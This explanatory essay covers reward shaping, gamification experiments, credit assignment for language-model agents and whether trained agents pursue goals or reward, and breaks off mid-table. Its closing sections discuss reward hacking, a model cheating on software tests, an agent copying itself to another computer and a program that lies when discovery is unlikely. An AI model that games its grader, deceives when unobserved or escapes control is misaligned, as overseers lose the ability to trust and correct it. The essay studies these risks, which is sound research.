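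### Points that help people plan

People, like the student, often look only at the next reward. In the *Computing Optimal Incentive Structures* project at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, the psychologist Falk Lieder and his colleagues proposed giving people the student's bonuses as points, which they call optimal gamification. They published four experiments in 2019.

In the first, 186 people routed an aeroplane between six cities for 24 rounds. Each flight gained or lost points, and after each flight there was a one-in-six chance that the round would end. The best route included large early losses, which people tend to avoid. The researchers changed the points shown on the map but scored everyone by the original points.

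- Fifty people saw the original points and lost a median of 18.75 per round.
- Forty-seven saw points that included the ideal bonus and gained a median of 5.
- Forty saw bonuses from a rough potential, the distance to the most profitable city. They did better than the unaided players but worse than those with the ideal bonus.
- Forty-nine saw an extra 50 points on every flight that brought them closer to that city, with no penalty for flying away. They did no better than the unaided players.

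The last group received the same kind of reward as in the bicycle example. Their bonus made a costly short cut to the profitable city look like part of the best route, so even a perfect planner would have chosen the wrong route.

The second experiment used the same game with 316 people and tested how to present the bonus. Unaided players lost a median of $0.73 per round. Players gained $0.42 when the flight prices included the bonus and $0.17 when stars showed the bonus and price combined, a difference that could be due to chance. When the stars showed only the bonus and players had to add the price themselves, they lost $0.50, which was not reliably better than no help.

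In the third experiment, which was closer to ordinary life, 111 people had ten days to do five daunting writing tasks and received $20 if they finished all five. The ideal points for a task depended on how much closer it brought the writer to the $20, so harder tasks earned more points.

| What the list showed | People | Finished all five |
|---|---|---|
| No points | 29 | 58.6% |
| The same points for every task | 28 | 53.6% |
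| Ideal points | 28 | 78.6% |
| Ideal points, displayed as dollars | 26 | 92.3% |

In the two groups with ideal points, 85.2% of people finished, compared with 56.1% in the other two. Most of the benefit came at the first task, which 87% of people with ideal points completed, compared with 60% of the others. Of everyone who completed one task, 95% went on to complete them all.

The fourth experiment added five tasks that were just as long but belonged to a project worth only $1. Of the 200 people who signed up, 45 opted out before the main part. Without points, 32.6% of participants did some work on the $1 project. That share was 41.9% when points depended on a task's length, and 11.1% with ideal points, which were negative for those tasks. The share who finished the $20 project rose from 34.9% without points to 42.2% with ideal points, but that difference could easily be chance. The experiment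 therefore gives better evidence that ideal points steered people away from low-value work than that they helped people get more valuable work done.

In all four experiments, the researchers knew what success was worth because they had drawn the flight map or offered the $20 themselves. This let them calculate the values behind the ideal bonus.

### Pricing a real to-do list

On a real to-do list, the user has to supply the information the researchers already had. *Optimal to-do list gamification* (Stojcheski, Felso and Lieder, 2021) describes a system in which the user enters a value and a deadline for each goal, the tasks that lead to it and an estimate of how long each task will take. She also enters how many hours she wants to work today and on a typical day. The program multiplies her time estimates by 1.39, because people tend to underestimate how long things take, and lowers a goal's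 value if its deadlines pass.

The program then has to find the value of every combination of finished and unfinished tasks. Thirty tasks have 2³⁰ combinations, or about a billion. If they belong to three goals with ten tasks each, the program can treat each goal separately and has only 2³ + 3 × 2¹⁰ = 3,080 combinations to evaluate. Each goal then counts as one long action, like the options in the previous section.

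The app has to depart from the bare theorem in two ways. First, the designers put the reward for reaching a goal in a separate step after its last task, because otherwise that task could get a negative bonus, as the student's third block did. Second, they add the same constant to every task's points so that the points on the list add up to the total value of the goals. This doesn't affect which task ranks first, but it can change whether a task looks better than resting, much as the teacher's 10 points per session changed whether finishing looked better than carrying on.

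This version assumed that the user could do everything on time. *Optimal To-Do List Gamification for Long Term Planning* (Consul, Stojcheski and colleagues, 2021) dropped that assumption and let users add several levels of subgoals. For each subgoal, users can say how important it is, whether the larger goal requires it, and how much it is worth for its own sake.

In one example, goal A is worth 1,000 points, takes 12 units of time and is due in 12. Goal B is worth 500 and has a later deadline. Goal C is worth 5,000 and is due in 50 units, but one of its essential tasks takes 400. The program gives the most points to A's tasks and, once A is complete, to B's. After that, the best remaining task for C has 7 points and doing nothing has 10.11, so the user should rest. This is sound advice because C can't be finished in time, yet a simple ranking by value would have put C first.

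Consul and colleagues tried the method on 28 made-up lists, with a simulated user who always did the task with the most points. This user earned exactly as much with the method's points as with points from a slower, exact calculation. The method can also handle a list of 576 tasks. These tests show that it calculates points accurately from the numbers the user enters. For "live in Spanish", she would have to enter a value, a deadline and a complete set of tasks with their durations. If she guessed these, the points could be wrong even though the program would return them to three decimal places.

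### Forty days with a chatbot

In *Gamification of Behavior Change*, Lieder, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried the approach with a chatbot instead of a to-do list. The chatbot helped people build a habit of drinking water at a fixed time each day. They recruited 132 people for a 40-day study. For the first 21 days, participants told the chatbot daily whether they had drunk the water.

The chatbot's model of a habit has one number, its strength s, between 0 and 1. Drinking the water raises s to s + 0.1 × (1 − s), and forgetting lowers it to 0.9 × s. The effort of drinking is 1 − s, so it gets easier as the habit grows. The model assumes that the habit is established once s passes 0.9. The points for drinking are

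13 × (1 − s), rounded to a whole number

Someone who had drunk the water on two of the previous seven days started with s = 2/7. She earned 9 points if she drank it on the first day and lost 4 if she didn't. As her habit grew stronger, she earned less for keeping it and generally lost more for breaking it.

During the 21 days, people with points drank the water on an average of 14.71 days. People who got reminders and encouraging messages averaged 11.64 days, as did people who got neither. The difference disappeared afterwards. All the groups had started at about 1.8 days a week and reported about 5.2 in the first follow-up, and their scores on a questionnaire about habit strength had risen by similar amounts. Perhaps setting a specific intention and reporting on it every day was enough to form the habit. Lieder and colleagues point out that the groups were too small to rule out a lasting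 benefit from the points.

The study also doesn't show whether the mathematics behind the points mattered, because no group received points from a simpler scheme, such as 5 points every time. The gain may have come from having points at all. The third experiment of 2019 is better evidence on this, since giving the same points for every task had no effect there. And the chatbot's model assumes that an established habit lasts forever, which Lieder and colleagues call highly simplistic.

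### Paying for half a novel

Someone on an internet forum described rewarding themselves with chocolate, one piece for starting a chore and another for finishing it. This worked well for washing dishes. But they also wrote fiction, in sessions that could last anywhere from half an hour to three days without reaching a natural end. Eating a chocolate whenever they got up from the desk might teach them to get up more often. How could they reward progress on a novel without also rewarding stopping?

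Sitting down and getting up again leaves the novel as it was, so under the theorem, ignoring discounting, the bonuses around that loop must add up to 0. If the writer gets a chocolate for sitting down and another for getting up, ten short sessions earn twenty chocolates and one long session earns two, even if they produce the same pages. The writer should instead tie the reward to the change in the novel. If each finished scene raises the potential by 1, five scenes earn five chocolates, whether they took one session or five, and getting up earns nothing.

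The same rule also requires the writer to give back a chocolate if a scene falls apart in revision. And since every ending must have the same potential, a writer who abandons the novel halfway has to give back all the chocolates earned so far. Otherwise the writer could keep earning chocolates by starting one novel after another and writing only the easy first chapters. Points are more practical than chocolates here because they can always be taken back.

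Others on the forum suggested a chocolate for every 30 minutes on task. This removes the reward for getting up, but it rewards hours at the desk rather than the novel itself, so a writer who never finishes gets the most chocolate. It may still be worth using for someone whose main difficulty is staying in the chair.

In *Gamify your goals*, Lieder recommends splitting a goal into milestones and awarding points for each in proportion to the progress it represents. If a blog post is worth 1,000 points, the first tenth of the work earns 100. He warns against rewarding improvement without deducting points for relapse. Someone who earns points for losing weight, but loses none for gaining it, can earn more by regaining the weight and losing it again. A rushed night before the deadline also shouldn't earn a month's worth of points, because that rewards procrastination.

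Readers of his post raised objections that bear on open-ended goals. One asked how a student of programming could know what a lesson is worth before knowing how good a programmer she will become. The same reader asked about upkeep, such as washing dishes, which prevents things from getting worse and never ends. For a meal worth 100 points that leaves 10 points' worth of dirty dishes, the reader proposed awarding 90 points for the cooking and 10 for the washing-up. This is effectively a potential, though the reader didn't call it one. Another reader mentioned goals with no clear path, where finding one is part of the work. A novelist on page 150 may not know whether she has written half the book or made a false start, so she can't say how far along she is.

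### The value nobody has

The theorem allows any potential, so a bad guess does no harm if the agent looks far enough ahead. Suppose the teacher underrates the stage after the first study block and gives it a potential of 60 instead of 80.5. The first block now has a shaped reward of −5 + 0.9 × 60 − 67.45 = −18.45, and the second has −5 + 0.9 × 95 − 60 = 20.5. Discounted by one step, the second reward is worth 18.45, which cancels the first, so studying still has a total of 0 and remains the best plan.

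The short-sighted student never gets that far, because she compares −18.45 for studying with −4.745 for the distraction and chooses the distraction. Bonuses are meant to help people like her, but they do so reliably only if the potential is close to the true value. A rough potential did help the player with the aeroplane, but someone who knew the whole map had chosen the target city.

For an open-ended goal, nobody knows the true value of each step. Someone learning Spanish can't calculate what a month of clumsy conversations is worth, so she might use her test scores as an estimate. But if a month of talking to neighbours lowers her grammar score, the bonus for that month is negative, and she is likely to go back to grammar exercises.

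She can at least revise her guess. If a dinner with friends leads her to lower the potential of her present state, the bonuses still cancel, as long as that evening's bonus includes the drop and the next bonus starts from the new figure. She loses points for the dinner, but her best plan doesn't change.

The theorem holds whether the original reward is good or bad. If the fitness assistant's reward is highest when the step tracker is on a paint shaker, it will still be highest there after potential-based bonuses for exercise are added. And if there is no reward for the whole goal, the bonuses can't supply one. Suppose the woman in Valencia has only her list, and a flat, a bank account and a residence permit each raise her potential. Once the bonuses cancel, every way of living has the same return, including staying in bed. For the list to affect which way of living has the highest return,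 she has to keep some of those points from cancelling, which makes them part of her goal.

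## Does reinforcement reach subtasks nobody foresaw?

The woman in Valencia can give herself points for getting a residence permit only if somebody put it on her list. Suppose nobody did, and in her second month in Spain a neighbour tells her that she needs a permit to stay. She has been praised for her Spanish for three years, but nobody has ever rewarded her for filling in an immigration form. She will probably still start on the form the next morning and feel pleased when a clerk stamps it.

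Simple temporal-difference learning doesn't explain this. It gave evening classes a value only after the learner had taken them and reached something better, and this woman has never applied for a permit. Cheng and Brown describe the general problem in *Goal Reduction with Loop-Removal Accelerates RL and Models Human Brain Activity*. Standard methods suit a fixed goal, such as winning at Go. If the goal changes during training, the agent can't reuse what it learned for the old one, and the number of combinations of situation and goal becomes enormous.

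The permit's value has to come from somewhere else. The permit might resemble things she already values, or she might work out that it leads to them. Or perhaps deciding to get it is enough to make getting it rewarding.

### Values that carry over to a new goal

An ordinary value function V(s) estimates the return from a state s for one fixed goal. A goal-conditioned value function V(s, g) also takes the goal g as an input, so a single network can learn from many goals at once. *Goal-Space Planning with Subgoal Models* (Lo, Roice and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual setup, in which the agent trains on a set of goals, is told which one applies at the start of each attempt, and is then expected to handle goals it has never seen.

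At first such an agent hardly ever reaches its goal, so it gets almost no reward to learn from. Hindsight experience replay addresses this by treating a failure to reach one goal as a success at reaching another. Suppose the woman sets out for the immigration office, takes the wrong bus and ends up at the town hall. For the goal "immigration office", every step of the trip earns 0. The algorithm stores a second copy of the trip with the goal changed to "town hall", so that the last step earns 1. When she later needs to register her address at the town hall, she already knows how to get there, although it was never her goal before. The technique doesn't give her a reason to go there, which has to come from something else. Cheng and Brown call it standard and use it in all the versions of the learning programs they compare.

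Successor features deal with a change in what is worth reaching. The designer describes each step by a list of features φ, and the reward is a weighted sum of them, r = w · φ. For a given policy, the agent learns the discounted total of each feature it can expect from a state:

ψ(s) = the average of φ₀ + γφ₁ + γ²φ₂ + …

The value of that policy is then

V(s) = w · ψ(s)

Only the weights w depend on the goal, so if the goal changes, the agent can put in new weights and recalculate the value of everything it knows how to do.

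Suppose the woman keeps track of two features, hours of Spanish spoken and official documents obtained, and knows two ways of dealing with an office. If she goes in person, she speaks Spanish for an hour on each of three mornings and gets the document on the last. With γ = 0.9, ψ = (1 + 0.9 + 0.81, 0.81) = (2.71, 0.81). If she hires an agency that works in English, she gets the document on the first morning and speaks no Spanish, so ψ = (0, 1).

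| Goal | Weights | In person | Agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practise Spanish | (1, 0) | 2.71 | 0 |
| Get a document | (0, 1) | 0.81 | 1 |

Until now she has cared only about practising. On the day she needs a permit, she changes the weights, and using the agency scores higher without any new experience. If she wants both, and values a document as much as ten hours of Spanish, going in person wins again by 10.81 to 10.

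This works because she was already counting documents before they mattered. If she had tracked only her Spanish, no choice of weights could have given a permit any value. The calculation also compares only the policies she already has, and the best way to get a permit may be one she has never tried. Values carried over from old goals are therefore least reliable in unfamiliar situations, where unforeseen subtasks tend to arise.

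### Planning through subgoals

If she knows what the permit leads to, she can calculate its value even though nothing like it has come up before. Lo and colleagues do this with a small map of subgoals. For each pair of neighbouring subgoals, the agent learns r(g, g′), the discounted reward it collects on the way from g to g′, and Γ(g, g′), the probability of getting there, discounted for the time it takes. The value of a subgoal is then

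v(g) = max over g′ of [r(g, g′) + Γ(g, g′)v(g′)]

Suppose a settled life in Valencia is worth 10. Getting there from the permit takes 1 point of effort, and Γ is 0.8, so the permit is worth −1 + 0.8 × 10 = 7. Getting from a rented flat to the permit takes 2 points, and Γ is 0.9, so the flat is worth −2 + 0.9 × 7 = 4.3.

The agent uses these values to assign values to ordinary situations by the same rule, choosing whichever nearby subgoal gives the highest result. It then uses the resulting values as potentials for reward shaping, so if the woman gets closer to the permit one morning, there is a bonus that same morning.

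This sped up learning in a four-room grid and in two games in which the agent steers a ball around obstacles. Lo and colleagues also trained agents to take the shorter of two routes through the four rooms, then placed a pool of lava on that route. Each square of lava took away 20 points, against 1 for an ordinary step. Over the next 100 attempts, agents with subgoals along the other route switched to it soonest, while those with no subgoals nearby seemed to switch least. The goal stayed the same, so this is stronger evidence about adapting to a changed world than about adapting to new goals.

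Badly placed subgoals hurt learning. When there was no lava and the only subgoals lay along the longer route, the agent learned that route and stuck to it. The shorter route was still the best policy, as the shaping theorem guarantees, but the agent explored too little to find it. Very inaccurate models, trained for only two passes through the data, also steered the agent towards a poor policy. With models trained for four passes, the agent reached the goal ten times faster.

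In *Learning with Expert Abstractions for Efficient Multi-Task Continuous Control*, Jewett and Saisubramanian (2025) tested planning on tasks the agent had not seen in training. A human expert supplies a simplified model of the world, such as a grid of cells with walls and objects. For each new task, a planner finds the shortest path through this model and gives a learned controller the next cell as its subgoal. The controller moves through a continuous space and earns shaping bonuses for reaching cells closer to the end of the plan.

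The controller trained on mazes with at most one wall to cross, then succeeded more than 90% of the time on mazes with two or three, without further training. In another task, it learned to deliver red and blue objects and then had to deliver green and yellow ones, which it did 60% of the time. The controller had not encountered green in training, but the planner converted "the green ball" into a position, and the controller had already learned to go to a position.

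With a coarser model that recorded only rooms and which objects were near each other, the controller failed on the new colours. It did much better once the subgoal included the target object's position. So planning can handle an unforeseen task if it turns the task into subgoals that are familiar to the controller.

A wrong abstraction can also produce an unreachable subgoal. Jewett and Saisubramanian found that a naive version of their grid didn't record which side of a locked door the agent was on, so the planner could set it a subgoal it couldn't reach. They fixed this by assigning the space on each side of the door to the neighbouring cell. A newcomer's plan can have the same fault. If it records only that she is "in Spain", and not whether she is a visitor or a resident, it may include signing an employment contract before she legally can.

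Both systems rely on a map that somebody drew, whereas Cheng and Brown train a network to propose subgoals from the agent's own random walks. The subgoals it learns from are places the agent passed on its way from start to finish. Because a random walk contains many detours, their program first removes the loops, the stretches in which the agent returned to somewhere it had already been. They score a subgoal by dividing the shortest distance to the goal by the distance via the subgoal. If the immigration office is 10 streets away and the route via the bakery is 12, the bakery scores 0.83. Removing loops produced better subgoals than using the raw walks, and both methods were far better than choosing places at random.

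The network can also keep breaking a subgoal down until the next step is close enough to be easy. In a treasure-hunting task, activity patterns in parts of the network matched patterns in people's brain scans, which suggests that people may find subgoals in a similar way. But the network learns from places the agent has visited, and the woman has never been to an immigration office.

### Credit for steps an agent came up with itself

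An agent built on a language model can think of going to the immigration office without having been there, and will try other steps that no designer listed. The problem is how to reinforce the useful steps when a single reward arrives at the end.

*Self-Credit* (Yin, Yin et al., 2026) gives the example of a question about when Catherine, of the birthplace of Franco Silva, died. An agent has to discover that Silva, an actor, was born in Genoa, and then look up Catherine of Genoa, who died on 15 September 1510. Nobody tells it to do either, and in the example some attempts end with a date in 1995 instead.

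Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, measure how much each turn helped by how predictable the right answer has become. After every search or page the agent opens, a frozen copy of the original model calculates the average log-probability of the words in the right answer, given everything the agent has found so far. The further this is below 0, the larger the remaining gap, d. The credit for a turn is

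credit = log(d before the turn / d after it)

A turn that halves the gap gets a reward of log 2, or about 0.69. One attempt at the question about Catherine might go as follows, with invented gaps.

| Turn | Gap afterwards | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| (Start) | 4 | |
| Searches for "death of Catherine" | 4 | 0 |
| Searches for Silva's birthplace | 2 | 0.69 |
| Opens an obituary of Silva | 2.5 | −0.22 |
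| Opens a page about Catherine of Genoa | 0.5 | 1.61 |

The credits add up to log(4/0.5), or 2.08, and any route between the same two gaps would give the same total. As with potential-based bonuses, an agent can't earn more by repeating a search. If the agent then wrote down the wrong date, the search for Silva's birthplace would still get credit, whereas a reward for the outcome alone would give it none. In practice, Tao and colleagues give each turn some credit for the progress made in the next few turns, because a search may do no more than find a link that a later turn opens. They add the resulting credit to the ordinary reward for a correct answer.

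The agents trained on made-up research questions with a fixed collection of documents. On BrowseComp-Plus, which also uses a fixed collection, the score of a 4-billion-parameter model rose from 7.2 to 35.6, and that of a 30-billion-parameter model rose from 8.4 to 42.6. On the open web, which it had not used in training, the larger model scored 52.0 on GAIA, a test of general assistants, and 45.0 on xbench-DeepSearch. These scores show that the agent could use what it had learned in a new setting, but not how much of its skill came from the turn-by-turn credit.

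Yin and colleagues provide a better comparison. Their agent summarises its work whenever its notes grow too long, and in each summary it cites the earlier turns that mattered. An agent that assigns its own credit could simply cite everything, so the training program compares the citations across several attempts at the same question. It matches searches that found much the same documents and then adjusts the credit:

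- If at least two successful attempts cite a turn and no failed one does, the turn gets extra credit.
- If successful and failed attempts both cite it, it gets no more credit than an uncited turn.
- If at least two failed attempts cite it and no successful one does, it can get an extra penalty.

The agent trained on about 1,000 research questions with offline documents. In tests that again used the open web, it beat agents trained with the strongest competing methods by 4.9 points on GAIA and 4.7 on xbench-DeepSearch. On BrowseComp-Plus it led by 8.5 points with a smaller model and 5.6 with a larger one, but that test had only 83 questions, so 8.5 points is about seven questions.

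In *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026) use the language model itself to revise the estimated value of each step after an attempt. They report better results than earlier methods on three benchmarks, including simulated shopping and household tasks.

Because none of these methods needs a list of useful steps, reinforcement can reach a subtask that no designer foresaw, provided the agent tries it and somebody can tell whether the whole attempt succeeded. Zhang notes that researchers have evaluated such methods on attempts of 5 to 30 turns, and calls credit assignment with learned or uncertain rewards "largely unsolved". Tao and colleagues' method also needs the exact words of the right answer. Nobody has those for a good life in Valencia, so the method can't be used to calculate how much the permit helped.

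### Goals that are rewarding as soon as someone adopts them

People don't seem to need correct answers specified in advance. *Executive function supports single-shot endowment of value to arbitrary transient goals* (McDougle, Ballard and colleagues, 2020) tested whether something can act as a reward simply because a person has just adopted it as a goal. The goals were abstract, fractal-like images, and each image served as a goal only once per participant.

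One of the six experiments in *Reward function compression facilitates goal-dependent reinforcement learning* is a close replication that shows how such a task works. At the start of each trial, the participant sees two new images, one labeled "Goal" and the other "Nongoal". Then a picture appears, and the participant presses one of three keys. The right key for that picture brings up the goal image, and a wrong key brings up the nongoal image. In a comparison condition, the feedback is +1 or +0 instead. The pictures come back many times, so the participant can learn which key goes with each, but the goal images change on every trial.

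McDougle and colleagues found that fractal images could take the place of rewards in learning, even when people had first seen them only seconds earlier. The images were too new to have gained their value by leading to good things in the past. They also produced reward-like signals in the brain's dopamine circuits. Activity in the prefrontal cortex, which helps people hold a goal in mind, seemed to shape those signals. The researchers conclude that people may be able to learn from reward functions of almost any degree of abstraction.

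If so, the permit need not have been linked to reward before. Once the woman decides to get it, a stamped form counts as success, and her brain can reinforce whatever she did to get the stamp.

Despite this flexibility, participants learned less well from goal images than from points. In another of the six experiments, 54 students learned which key to press for each picture, six pictures at a time. They did worse with goal images even when the same image was the goal throughout a block, and worse still as the number of different goal images rose from one to four. Yet each trial began with a reminder of the current goal, and they recognised the images about as well as they did the points. They probably learned less well because holding goals in mind takes up working memory that people also need for learning.

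Another 51 students learned better when the goal images in a block followed a simple rule, such as all being filled shapes, than when they had to consider shape, colour and filling together. The number of images and how often they appeared were the same in both cases. A newcomer who adopts a permit, a bank account, a tax number and a doctor as separate goals in the same week may learn less from each success than one who treats them all as a single goal, "getting registered". This is a large extrapolation, because the goals in the experiment lasted only seconds or minutes and were set by the experimenter.

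### Upstream and downstream of the reward signal

The woman also has to keep caring about her permit. If it expires in a drawer and nothing bad happens that day or the next, an agent that learns from experience might conclude that an expired permit is harmless.

Byrnes illustrates this kind of problem with a spider in *Reward Function Design*. Evolution could build a brain that detects a big spider in view and sends a negative reward, but it could not build a detector for a nearby spider that is out of sight, because there is no direct sign of one. The two situations have a lot in common, and Byrnes distinguishes two places where a brain or a program could use the resemblance.

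Generalisation downstream of the reward signal happens in the value function. When a person closes her eyes to a spider, the hidden spider seems bad at first because it resembles a visible one. But the reward is zero while the spider is hidden, so the learning algorithm gradually moves the hidden spider's value towards zero, and she learns to feel better by closing her eyes. If that value starts at −8 and the step size α is 0.5, it is −4 after one uneventful encounter, −2 after the next, and about −0.01 after ten.

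Generalisation upstream of the signal happens before the reward is calculated. A learned predictor responds to a hidden spider much as it would to a visible one, and triggers a real negative reward, say −5. The value then settles at −5 however often nothing happens, because each encounter brings the penalty again. So only upstream generalisation can keep reinforcing something the reward function cannot itself detect. Byrnes thinks human brains have such predictors, and that they explain how a person can get a reward just by thinking, as when she realises that a confusing remark an hour ago was a compliment.

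If hidden spiders often crawl into view, though, ordinary temporal-difference learning will pass some of the penalty for visible spiders back to hidden ones, and the value of a hidden spider will stay negative. The distinction matters when the consequences are rare, far off or never reach the agent. An expired permit is one example, since a person may have one for years before anyone asks to see it.

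The images in the one-shot experiment look more like upstream generalisation, because they acted as rewards themselves, although the experiment wasn't designed to test Byrnes's idea. His account of the brain remains a hypothesis, and it requires a predictor that doesn't unlearn the resemblance the way the value function does. A predictor that responds to thoughts can also respond to the wrong ones. If imagining the stamped permit is pleasant enough, the woman may spend the evening imagining it instead of working to get it.

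### Subtasks with a pull of their own

A subtask that has become rewarding may stay attractive when it no longer helps. In *The contribution of striatal pseudo-reward prediction errors to value-based decision-making*, Mas-Herrero, Sescousse and colleagues (2019) tested whether people come to prefer reaching a subgoal even when it brings them no extra money.

Their participants chose between two keys, each of which fit a different kind of locked box, and could win 25 cents if the box opened and had money in it.

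| | Box opens | An open box has money | Overall chance of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| First key | 70% | 30% | 21% |
| Second key | 30% | 70% | 21% |

The two keys earned equal rewards, but people had the small success of opening a box more than twice as often with the first. In two-thirds of the trials they had to use a particular key, so they got to know both. When they were free to choose, the 20 participants picked the first key 58% of the time. The preference grew with experience, from 54% in the first half to 62% in the second. Eight people clearly favoured the first key and none the second. A further 19 people showed the same bias with arbitrary symbols instead of keys and locks, so it didn't depend on past experience of opening things.

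In brain scans, the ventral striatum, a region involved in learning from reward, responded both to unexpected money and to unexpectedly opening a box. People whose striatum responded more strongly to the boxes, relative to the money, chose the first key more often.

The preference cost participants nothing, since both keys paid the same. Mas-Herrero and colleagues are careful not to call it a mistake, and they didn't test whether people would give up money to open more boxes. But choices outside the laboratory are rarely so evenly matched. A woman who has spent a year getting forms stamped might come to prefer applying for one more certificate to having dinner with the neighbours, because the certificate office reliably gives her something to take home.

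## Does a trained agent pursue the goal or the signal?

A woman who skips dinner with the neighbours to visit the certificate office now wants something that was only supposed to help her settle in Spain. She may want certificates, the clerk's approval, or the small satisfaction of finishing something, and it is hard to tell which. Programmers have the same difficulty with a trained agent. It may be pursuing the goal, something that usually went with the goal in training, or the reward itself, and its behaviour looks the same until it faces a situation where these would lead to different actions.

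### Reward as reinforcement

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that reward strengthens the thoughts that led to it, and that many researchers misunderstand this when they expect a very capable agent to want reward. Suppose someone eats pizza with friends, and the taste releases reward in her brain. Learning then strengthens the thoughts that led to the bite, such as "the pizza shop is nearby" and "it will be fun to see my friends". None of these is about reward, so she becomes keener on pizza evenings but not on reward itself. If she had been thinking about how rewarding the pizza would be, learning would have strengthened that thought instead. Turner suggests calling reward a "cognition-updater", which sounds less like something to want.

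A standard formula shows how this works. Suppose an agent can think about a situation in several ways. Each way i has a score xᵢ, and a higher score gives it a higher probability pᵢ. In the simplest policy-gradient method, which adjusts a policy directly, the average change in a score is

Δxᵢ = αpᵢ(Rᵢ − R̄)

Rᵢ is the average reward after thinking in way i, R̄ is the average over all ways, and α is the step size.

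Suppose a robot earns 1 point for putting litter in a bin. It thinks "there's litter, pick it up" 20% of the time and "picking that up will earn reward" 0.2% of the time. Either thought gets the litter into the bin, and anything else earns 0. The average reward R̄ is then 0.202, so the first thought's score rises by about 0.16α and the second's by about 0.0016α. The robot learns to care about litter a hundred times faster than about reward, and a thought it never has gets no reinforcement.

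If this robot later discovers that its rewards come from a person pressing a button, it has no obvious motive to press it itself. It may even have a reason not to, because it can predict that pressing the button would teach it to care about buttons, and the litter would stay on the floor. Turner calls an agent a reward optimiser only if it would reliably choose getting the reward without doing the task over doing the task unrewarded, and doesn't expect ordinary training to produce one.

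Training selects agents that get high reward, but those agents may not want high reward, although people often argue that they should. Evolution selected people for spreading their genes, yet few people have that as their aim. Selecting for reward also selects for whatever accompanies it during training. If an agent earns reward by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training favours a liking for red objects as strongly as a desire for reward.

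Textbook proofs that certain agents end up maximising reward assume that the agent explores everything. Turner points out that if these proofs applied to people, everyone would eventually cross the world to take cocaine.

### A small, steady advantage

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, was incredulous when Turner put this view to him after a talk. One reader suggested that Bengio and Turner were talking about different things, since training does search for a policy that gets high reward, whether or not that policy aims for reward. Turner replied that Bengio had been talking about the trained policy.

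An objection in the comments on the post is harder to answer. An agent that wants reward earns more of it than one that wants to do the task, unless doing the task always earns the most reward. When a person gives the rewards, an agent can nearly always earn slightly more by working out what that person will like.

Suppose the robot now thinks about litter 99% of the time and earns an average of 0.95, because its supervisor sometimes overlooks a clean corner. The other 1% of the time, it thinks about what the supervisor will notice and earns 1. R̄ is then 0.9505. By the same formula, the score for thinking about the supervisor rises by about 0.0005α per update, and the score for thinking about litter falls by the same amount. The shift is very slow at first, but it always goes in the same direction.

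Turner's argument also assumes that thoughts about reward are rare early in training. But a language model has already read about graders and software tests before reinforcement learning begins, and Turner had not yet analysed that case. What the model learns beforehand may matter a great deal. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) tracked the internal features of language models during training and found only small, gradual changes, mostly in features related to formatting. Directly adjusting those features recovered about 80% of the gains from reinforcement learning. This fits Turner's view that reward strengthens thoughts the model already has, but those may include thoughts about what the grader is checking. Other researchers argue that long training also teaches models new ways to reason.

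Olli Järviniemi reviewed the post favourably, withdrew the review, and later restored it with a clarification. He still agreed that reward does not become an agent's aim by definition, but he thought reward-seeking was very likely in practice, citing Claude Sonnet 3.7's cheating on software tests. His view is probably the fairest reading of the argument, which removes a reason for assuming that agents will want reward but leaves open whether a particular agent does.

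### Why people avoid addictive drugs

Turner limits the post to agents that don't plan with a model of the world, while Byrnes is mainly concerned with agents that do. In *Reward Function Design*, he explains that such an agent judges an imagined plan with its learned value function. The reward function is used only after the agent has acted, when its output corrects the value function for next time.

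Many people refuse to try an addictive drug because they don't want to become addicted. The brain's reward function would assign the drug a high reward, but their learned value function assigns a low value to the plan of taking it, so they never have the experience that might change their minds. Some people also take medicine to make the reward match their values. For example, someone who drinks too much may take disulfiram, which makes drinking alcohol unpleasant.

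A person who avoids something rewarding would call it self-control, but a programmer who wrote an agent's reward function would see an agent that avoids what the function rewards and edits the function when it disagrees with it. Byrnes counts this behaviour as goal misgeneralisation. Updates to the value function will eventually correct most mistakes, but for some plans, such as the agent copying itself to another computer, the correction comes too late.

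Avoiding temptation protects a value only if the agent already has that value, and it may have learned something similar from the reward instead. In a well-known experiment, an agent rewarded for collecting a coin learned to run to the right, where the coin had always been. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied over 100 ways of training agents on one or more tasks in sequence, and tested the agents in over 250 unfamiliar environments, where their behaviour depended largely on which features were salient. If people learn in a similar way, someone might get attached to stamped certificates because they are much easier to notice than the gradual feeling of being at home.

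### Honesty and not getting caught

Byrnes calls a reward function "behaviourist" if it depends only on visible actions and the state of the world, as nearly all published ones do. Such a function can penalize a lie only if the lie is detected, so he expects agents to learn to avoid getting caught.

Suppose a tutoring program gains 2 points whenever it falsely reports that a pupil did her exercises, and loses 10 if someone finds out. If c is the chance of discovery, a lie earns 2 − 10c points on average, so the program gains by lying whenever c is below 20%. Raising the penalty to 100 lowers that threshold to 2% but doesn't remove it. A program that accurately learns what a lie is worth has learned to estimate c. Byrnes fears that a very capable agent would go further, behaving well while it waits for a chance to do something far worse undetected.

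Turner's account makes honesty more plausible. If people catch all of a program's early lies, it may stop considering lies long before it meets one it could get away with. Whether this happens probably depends on how early and how often it gets away with lying.

People often behave well even when nobody could find out. Byrnes imagines an all-powerful being who offers to destroy a distant planet of happy aliens in return for a small bubble tea for his wife. He would refuse even though the aliens could never affect him, because the thought of their suffering would immediately hurt. In his theory, the brain learns what other people are like when they are present and stops revising that model when they are absent, so the pain of imagining their suffering doesn't wear off. He also suggests that people get a faint reward whenever they imagine how others see them, perhaps 10,000 times a day, and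 call this feeling pride.

An engineer who wanted something similar in a machine would have to reward its thoughts as well as its actions, which requires a way to read those thoughts. Byrnes offers this as a research direction and doesn't claim to have a design.

Byrnes also describes a dilemma about how closely an agent's motives should follow the reward. If learning continues without limit, the motives fit the reward function too well, including its mistakes. A tutor that keeps learning from its pupil's ratings may discover that she is happiest after easy lessons. If learning stops early, the motives fit too loosely, and the agent has to extend them to situations it never met in training. A tutor whose motives stopped changing after the first term might still regard ordering lunch as the best Spanish a pupil could achieve. Byrnes thinks that stopping all learning of motives at a fixed time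 is too crude and that pausing it selectively, as seems to happen with compassion, could help. But then the result may depend on what the agent happened to learn first.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Reward-seeking is easy to confuse with reward hacking. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, uses examples to distinguish reward hacking, which is about what a model does, from reward-seeking, which is about why it does it.

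| | Reasons about what will earn reward | Does not |
|---|---|---|
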